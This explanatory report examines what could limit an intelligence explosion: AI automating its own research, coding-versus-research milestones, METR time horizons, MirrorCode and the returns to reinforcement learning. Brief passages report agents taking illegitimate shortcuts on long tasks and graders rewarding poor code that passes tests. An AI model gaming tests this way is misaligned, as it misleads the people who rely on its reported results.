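# Bottlenecks to an intelligence explosion in the next few years: computing power, training environments, and the gap between coding and research

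## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could hold one back?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating improvement in artificial intelligence that occurs because AI systems improve their successors. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument that one could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

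Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything. The modern version needs only AI that can do AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI models. More capable AI can do more of this work, which can in turn produce more capable AI. Companies already hand part of the work to AI. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

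AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when this process runs with no human help. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it similarly, as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic thinks current trends point to this outcome "given enough compute" (computing power), but says it is not inevitable.

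A feedback loop can explode, or it can settle down if each round of improvement takes more effort than the last round saved. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, describes a path on which AI takes over more and more research activities until it runs the whole process. Capabilities could then expand very fast if no persistent bottleneck emerges. Knowing how a company makes a model helps show where one might emerge.

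### How a company makes a model

The first stage is pretraining. A developer feeds an enormous amount of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network predicts the text piece by piece, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the values to make later predictions slightly better. The result, called a base model, contains a lot of knowledge about the world and about code. It can continue a document plausibly, but it hasn't been trained to complete tasks.

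In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model practices tasks inside a training environment, a simulated workplace with tools and a grader. For a coding task, the environment might hold a program with a bug, and the grader might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. If the model attempts the repair sixteen times and four attempts pass, training adjusts the model to make it more likely to work the way it did in those four.

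When a computer can check the answer like this, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The writer Eryk Salvaggio credits it with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics (Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Without such a check, the grade can come from a person, a written rubric or another AI model.

All of this uses computing power, and so does the research behind it. An AI company spends its compute in three ways:

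- Training compute goes into models that the company intends to use.
- Experiment compute goes into trying out research ideas.
- Inference compute runs the finished models, both for customers and for any AI agents that do the company's own research.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a leading AI company. One big training run uses most of the compute. Several research teams share the rest, and each does a small training run every week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at the smallest scale move up to the next, and those that keep working eventually go into the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments, so they are rarely idle. A company that used many AIs as researchers would need chips to run them and more chips for their experiments.

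### The milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* is one of the research papers behind AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It divides progress toward superintelligence into steps, and most later forecasts use the same or similar steps. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's forecasting method, keeping the sequence of steps but changing several definitions.

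| Step | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | *Superhuman coder*: does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. With 5% of its compute the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. | *Automated Coder*: replaces the whole coding staff. With 5% of its compute and no human coders, a company would go as fast as one with human coders and no AI. |
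| All of AI research | *Superhuman AI researcher*: does the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers. | *Superhuman AI Researcher*: has research judgement as good as a staff made up entirely of copies of the top researcher, on 1% of the compute. It must also be an Automated Coder. |
| Far beyond the best researcher | *Superintelligent AI researcher*: stands above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company. | The same idea, with the gap in standard deviations of human skill. |
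| Everything | *Artificial superintelligence*: stands above the best professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median. | The same for virtually all cognitive tasks. One step earlier comes an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all of them. |

The two coding milestones differ greatly. The superhuman coder has to be far faster than the best engineer. The Automated Coder only has to be useful enough that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it. A forecast date for one milestone therefore doesn't apply to the other. The "30 times" in the stronger test refers to how long tasks take, so an agent that types no faster than a person but never pursues a wrong approach could achieve part of that speedup.

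Kokotajlo and Lifland measure gaps between researchers in ratios, so "twice the gap" means the ratio squared. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's work would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's.

The term "automated AI researcher" is looser than any of these. It covers an AI that does all of an AI researcher's job, including choosing questions and judging results. The superhuman AI researcher is a demanding version of it.

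### Why coding and research are separate steps

AI companies have long divided their research between two kinds of staff, and Toner and colleagues list the typical tasks of each. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, collect data and build simulation environments. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. The two jobs overlap in practice, but an AI could be superb at the engineer's tasks and mediocre at the scientist's.

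Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate the engineering half first, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a computer can test whether a program works. There are fewer examples of choosing experiments to learn from, and the choices are harder for a computer to check. With their superhuman coder, elite human scientists would therefore still decide what to try, and large teams of agents would carry it out. The scientists would contribute research judgement, or research taste, which is the skill of telling which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

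Estimates of the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland divided theirs into three cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 55% chance that the coder would lack skills that its training environments never taught. Developers would then have to build new environments, in which an agent might manage a research team or predict the result of an experiment before it is run. They gave the remaining 30% to a deeper obstacle that more engineering would not remove, such as a need for models that learn from much less data.

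Some forecasters do not treat coding and research judgement as separate skills. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a rival model without this distinction in February 2026, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Because the model is simpler, it forecasts when automation arrives but not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

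The last step, from an AI that matches the best researcher to superintelligence, is separate because people no longer contribute to the research. Its speed therefore depends on what AI systems can do by themselves. In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly the AI's research judgement improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Faster work and faster progress

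People often mix up two numbers when they discuss how much faster a company's models would improve if it had a superhuman coder. A *labour speed-up* is how many times more work a researcher or engineer gets done with AI help. A *progress speed-up* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because of that help. The progress speed-up is usually smaller, because research needs computing power as well as labour. For example, if an experiment takes three days to run, writing its code faster doesn't shorten the run.

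Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent coding and half spent waiting for experiments, reading the results and arguing about what to do next. If the engineers' labour speed-up at coding is 100, the project still takes 50.5 days, so it finishes slightly less than twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar reasoning to the superhuman coder. They estimate that it would speed up coding about 100 times, counting its extra copies and skill as well as its pace, and guess that software progress would go about 5 times faster. That is more than the arithmetic above would give, partly because a company with instant code could use its chips for the most promising experiments instead of whatever is ready to run, as it does today. Their guesses for the later milestones are 25 times for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for full superintelligence.

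They define this multiplier as the number of weeks a company would need without AI to achieve what it achieves in one week with AI help, assuming no significant growth in compute in either case. A multiplier of 5 means the company makes five weeks' progress in one. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms. Progress from buying more chips is separate, and faster programming doesn't speed it up.

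The gap between the speed-up in researchers' labour and the speed-up in overall progress matters well before full automation. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress in AI R&D would reach twice its normal speed when the labour speed-up reached about 3.5. If so, a company could truthfully report that its researchers get three times as much done while its models improve less than twice as fast. Surveys of engineers often measure only the speed-up in coding, which is narrower still. AI Futures Project now prefers that measure for forecasting the Automated Coder.

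### With or without new chips

AI models improve because developers use more computing power or use it better. The second route is called "software", which in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers nearly everything except hardware: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of more than tenfold a year in what forecasters call *effective compute*.

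A software-only intelligence explosion would use only the second route. The number of chips stays fixed while AI researchers find better algorithms and data. The same chips then train a better model, which does better research. Efficiency gains also help, because if a new version of the AI researcher needs half as many chips, the company can run twice as many copies.

The other kind of explosion depends on physical production. AI designs better chips, or helps build more factories and power stations, and the extra hardware makes the next models stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the resulting industrial growth as an explosion in its own right. This kind of explosion has longer lead times because a new chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a better algorithm can be put to use almost immediately.

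"Almost at once" slightly overstates the speed, because a company has to train a new model before many software improvements take effect, and training can last months. When the AI Futures Project built this delay into its model in 2026, very fast explosions became less likely. Forethought's analysis holds the supply of chips fixed to find out whether software improvements alone would be enough, though nobody expects the supply to stay fixed. Forethought notes that growth in hardware would make an explosion more likely than its analysis implies.

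### Where the bottlenecks sit

Each turn of the loop begins when a company trains a model, so the first possible limit is training compute. Chips, electricity and money limit the size of the training run, and therefore how much data the model can process during pretraining and how long it can practise afterwards.

If a company cannot build enough varied environments for a model to practise in, the model may become excellent at a few kinds of task but stay weak at the long, untidy projects that make up an engineer's work. Each environment also needs a grader that can tell good work from bad. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a test that lets poor code through teaches the model to write poor code that passes. According to a technical paper that Salvaggio quotes, every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

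Limits on training compute, environments and grading could delay the superhuman coder. Research judgement becomes a limit once the coder exists and starts work on its successor. If people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, the loop can run no faster than they can do that work. The same three training limits apply to research judgement, since an AI would have to learn it through training too.

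Automated AI researchers would not have to wait for people, but they would still have to test their ideas. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a hundredth of the computing power for experiments. How much research sped up would depend on how far they could make up for the shortage by choosing experiments better and running smaller ones.

Diminishing returns could hold back an intelligence explosion because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling in software efficiency may take more work than the last. Forecasters express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. In the simplest models, which leave out the shortage of experiment compute, progress from fully automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down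 if *r* is below 1.

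## How close is AI to a superhuman coder?

By late 2026, AI agents had the speed and low cost of a superhuman coder on many tasks, and they could rebuild some programs that an engineer would need weeks to rebuild. They were much less reliable on long projects and on tasks with incomplete instructions. There is little evidence on how many kinds of coding they can do, because most public tests use general software rather than the code inside an AI company.

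### Measuring ability by task length

Ordinary coding benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure how fast models are improving. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then checks whether the model's repair passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years.

METR proposed a longer-lasting scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take experts two hours.

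According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets the human times by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them.

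The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it gives 80%.

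A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent with this horizon also can't necessarily replace 12 hours of a staff engineer's work, because METR's professionals come to each task cold, like a new contractor, and someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

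These are METR's estimates for leading models from December 2025 to May 2026:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

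The last figure in the table comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam. For comparison, Claude Opus 3 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes in March 2024.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

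The horizon used to double about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that by October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. That is within the earlier interval, so it isn't clear evidence of further acceleration. The change from seven months matters more, because at that rate the horizon grew about 3.3-fold in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months would raise that to about tenfold.

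### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Anyone who hands work to an agent wants it to succeed more than half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts its time horizon from 12 hours to 70 minutes, roughly a factor of ten.

This is partly because errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent's chance of finishing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same agent would have about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task.

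The agent succeeds much more often if it notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that fixes half of them has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step and finishes the 100 steps about 61% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, it finishes about 90% of the time. Halving the rate of unrepaired errors doubles the length of task the agent can finish at any given success rate, which is one way a modest gain in reliability can produce a large jump in the time horizon.

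Compounding alone, though, would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, not ten times. The rest of the difference arises because tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR looked at how GPT-5, released in August 2025, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More careful work might make it succeed more consistently on the mixed group, but it probably lacks some ability needed for the tasks it always fails. The model averages 80% only on much shorter tasks, few of which are beyond its abilities.

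Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 further gives a 90% horizon of about 18 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could substantially change the result. A company that wanted to stop checking its agents' work would care about success rates this high, but METR's tests provide little evidence about them.

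### Running out of long tasks

A curve is easiest to fit when the tests include many tasks on both sides of the point where success drops below half. By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. It had enlarged its collection in January (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new version as "nearly saturated".

With so few failures at the top, the estimate depends heavily on a small number of hard tasks. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, an increase that would take models well over a year at a doubling time of 129 days. In March 2026, METR also lowered its central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 12 when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In May it warned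 that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Replying to the LessWrong critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone from METR's side conceded the shortage of long tasks but defended the comparisons between models. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. If the tasks are too easy, all the models' time horizons will be overestimated. One model can therefore be clearly better than another even when it is uncertain whether the better model's time horizon is 10 hours or 40.

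Long tasks also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut. On tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. The November 2026 update eased the shortage of long tasks by adding some that would take people far longer, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes those human times as estimates.

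### MirrorCode: rebuilding a whole program

*MirrorCode*, by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a different approach to long tasks. An agent gets a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, along with the documentation and some example tests. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

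This design lets the testers set a very large job without writing a long specification, since the original program defines what the copy should do. They also hide about a third of the tests from the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of correct answers. According to Epoch AI, the finished code runs in a separate environment without the original program, and a task counts as solved only if the code passes every test. For the public leaderboard, each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

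The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with 56%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 32%. No model solved any of the largest tasks. One run on one of these tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an obscure one, so strictly speaking they didn't solve the task.

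Because MirrorCode's target programs are public, models have probably seen some of the original code during pretraining. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt several programs they didn't appear to have memorised, and had failed on others they did appear to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, but it may have helped. A more basic limitation is that few engineers get a specification this complete, so MirrorCode is weak evidence that agents can work out what someone wants, though it is good evidence that they can organise and finish a large piece of software.

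### Speed and cost

A superhuman coder must be 30 times faster than a company's best coder, and the gotree result allows a rough comparison with that requirement. Epoch AI estimated that the task would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, which is about 6 to 49 times faster. That range includes 30, but Epoch AI's estimate is for an engineer in general, and a company's best coder might well be quicker.

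The difference in cost is larger. The run cost $251, while even two weeks of work by an engineer at $100 an hour would cost $8,000.

The same advantage holds on small jobs. On 2 September 2026, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published results for 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), with a median time of 5.4 minutes and a total cost of $75, or about $1.20 per run. Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in just as many runs, but its median time was 9.7 minutes and its total cost was $120. Three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on one task that it never solved, and it succeeded in 58 of 60 runs on the other 20 tasks.

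These are prices for successful or nearly successful work. If an agent fails half the time and a person has to check which attempts failed, the person's time soon costs more than the agent's. The definition also limits how much computing power the copies may use, and we can't tell from customer prices whether any company could stay within that limit.

### The case that a superhuman coder is nearly here

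Optimists can point to the past year's progress, when agents improved most on the kinds of tasks they used to fail. Anthropic studied real sessions in which its staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. A separate Claude model judged whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

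*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that between September 2025 and May 2026, success rose from just under 80% to about 90% on trivial tasks and from under 40% to over 80% on substantial tasks. Success on open-ended problems, the hardest category, started below 20%. Over those eight months, the gap between trivial tasks and open-ended problems shrank from about 60 points to about 14.

One of Anthropic's examples began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two to three days. A superhuman coder would have to solve coding problems like this one, which had no neat specification.

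AI has already passed skilled people on narrower research coding tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The comparison with the researcher is fair because both start from the same code, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code is, so the 52-times result is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up real training runs.

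The quality of AI-written code has improved too. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Anthropic also ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

The 76% figure is the most relevant of these and the easiest to read too much into. Claude judged the results, and the mix of work changes over time. Engineers may give the agent more suitable problems as they learn what it is good at. The figure also covers only single sessions, which an engineer started and could have corrected. If a project needed five such sessions in a row and nobody repaired the failures, a 76% success rate per session would give the project about a one-in-four chance of success. But the figure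 predates Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so it probably understates what Anthropic's agents could do by the end of the year.

### Large codebases and loose instructions

Sceptics point out that coding tests are scored by computer, so testers have to define success exactly. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves coordinating with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes as real work does, where an engineer who deletes the wrong data can't simply start again.

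A codebase built up over many years also contains decisions nobody wrote down. A new feature may have to reuse an existing component, follow the project's conventions and avoid breaking code elsewhere. Code can pass all its tests and still fail on these points. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes recent agents wrote for SWE-bench.

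Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests for this directly. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They wrote grading criteria for things a good engineer would infer without being told. For example, the instructions might mention a bug in one part of the program that also exists in a neighbouring part. An agent that fixes only the bug it was told about leaves the software broken.

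On 27 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next best model, xAI's Grok 4.7, 28.6%. These are average scores rather than shares of tasks solved, because a solution gets zero if it fails any essential criterion and a weighted score otherwise. Grok 4.7 was only seven points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the test, which required smaller changes to smaller codebases and had fewer essential criteria. The gap more than doubled on the harder version, which suggests that models with similar scores on simpler work can differ a lot in thoroughness. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, Devin, says it found the same weaknesses through its work with customers.

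Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate their AI systems' 80% time horizons on real internal work, meaning how long a task can be, in human time, before the success rate drops below 80%. The estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark to the same models gave 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

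Much of that gap may come from whose time is used to measure task length. METR times people who have never seen the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be as much as 10 times faster. If researchers at OpenAI and Google judge task length by how long they would take, a task that METR rates at 160 minutes might count as 16 minutes there. This could explain a factor of 10, leaving a factor of three or four to be explained by messier work and vaguer requests.

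A constant gap of that size would not delay a superhuman coder for long. Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have handed over different kinds of work as the models improved. But if the slower growth continues, a superhuman coder could remain years away even as agents keep setting records on well-specified tasks.

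## How far can more computing power take coding agents?

More training compute makes coding agents better, but each improvement takes more compute than the last, and training on long projects takes an especially large amount. Even so, no shortage of chips had visibly slowed progress by the end of 2026, partly because companies learned to get much more out of each unit of computing power. As a result, some of the year's best models came from fairly modest training runs.

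### What each stage of training buys

Developers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says it measures how well the raw model can compress the information in text. The two descriptions are equivalent because text that a model predicts well can be stored in less space.

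As developers add compute, the loss falls along a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the loss that better prediction could still remove, so each further reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Toby Ord (2025) estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, or a millionfold increase over the three jumps. OpenAI then increased pretraining compute another tenfold for GPT-4.5 and quietly retired the model, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

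In reinforcement learning, an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens and get back a single score, whereas in pretraining a network gets feedback on every piece of text. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

But reinforcement learning teaches a model to use what it knows, and the loss hardly measures that skill. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports figures that Kaplan published for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

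| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so the losses of Claude and GPT models can't be compared. Within each company, though, ability rose a lot while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, because OpenAI had given o3 far more reinforcement learning.

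### A ceiling for each model and set of tasks

As compute increases, performance follows a different curve in reinforcement learning (RL) than in pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to measure the RL curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They did most of the work with a small, 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 of these problems from training and measured how often the model solved them every 100 training steps.

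The success rate traced an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here *R₀* is the model's success rate before RL, and *C* is the compute spent on RL. *A* is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from *R₀* to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

For one run of the paper's best recipe, *B* was about 2. At that value, a run gets 80% of the possible gain with twice *C_mid*, 94% with four times, and 99% with ten times. Doubling compute therefore helps much less once a run is well past *C_mid*.

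Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the results over the next 50,000 closely matched its forecast. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02 based on repeated runs.

A company can raise the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, although the longer attempts slowed learning at first. A larger model beat the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Several popular tweaks, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

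So the ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, and a company that reaches it has to change one of those before more compute will help. The figure of 0.61 can't be used to predict how well coding agents will do, because the experiments used mathematics and some short coding problems. Khatri and colleagues left agents that act over many steps to future work.

### Why cheap gains from reinforcement learning run out

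Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2025 from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised its score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate: 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

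RL was still a bargain, because companies started from so little of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, by Khatri and colleagues' account. At that level a tenfold increase adds about a third to the total training bill. The bargain disappears as RL's share grows:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Rise in total training compute |
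|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| from 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the 100% level in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind and expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase.

Ord also tried to estimate how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation, which is about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that this much extra pretraining improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more compute when the model runs. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, matching one generation would take a million times more RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, that would use five years of the world's electricity production.

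The table is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the millionfold estimate is much weaker. It multiplies two rough exchange rates, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the first chart. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, which means there is no exchange rate for those tasks.

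### Long tasks give fewer scores

Another problem is that the tasks coding agents most need to practise are long. An eight-hour attempt yields one score, which does little to show which of the agent's thousands of actions helped. In the same time, the agent could make 96 five-minute attempts and get a score for each.

RL multiplies the time agents spend on each task because it compares several attempts at it. Khatri and colleagues usually made 16. For a five-minute task, 16 attempts take 80 minutes of agent time in total, and for an eight-hour task they take 128 hours. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. If an agent succeeds at an eight-hour task 1% of the time, only about 15% of its groups of 16 will contain a success. Each useful group will then take an average of about 860 hours of work, compared with nine hours for five-minute tasks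 with the same success rate.

More chips let a company run the attempts at the same time, but they don't shorten each attempt. Khatri and colleagues' longest run on the small model had about 7,400 training steps. If each step had to wait for a new batch of eight-hour attempts, the run would take almost seven years, compared with 26 days for five-minute attempts. Developers reduce the wait by letting the agents keep working while the training program updates the model. Khatri and colleagues' recipe lets training run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts it learns from, which would cut the seven years to about ten months.

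Longer answers may also explain part of Ord's result, because reasoning models tend to write more as RL proceeds. If answer length grew in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute would allow only 10 times more steps, which would halve the slope on a chart like OpenAI's.

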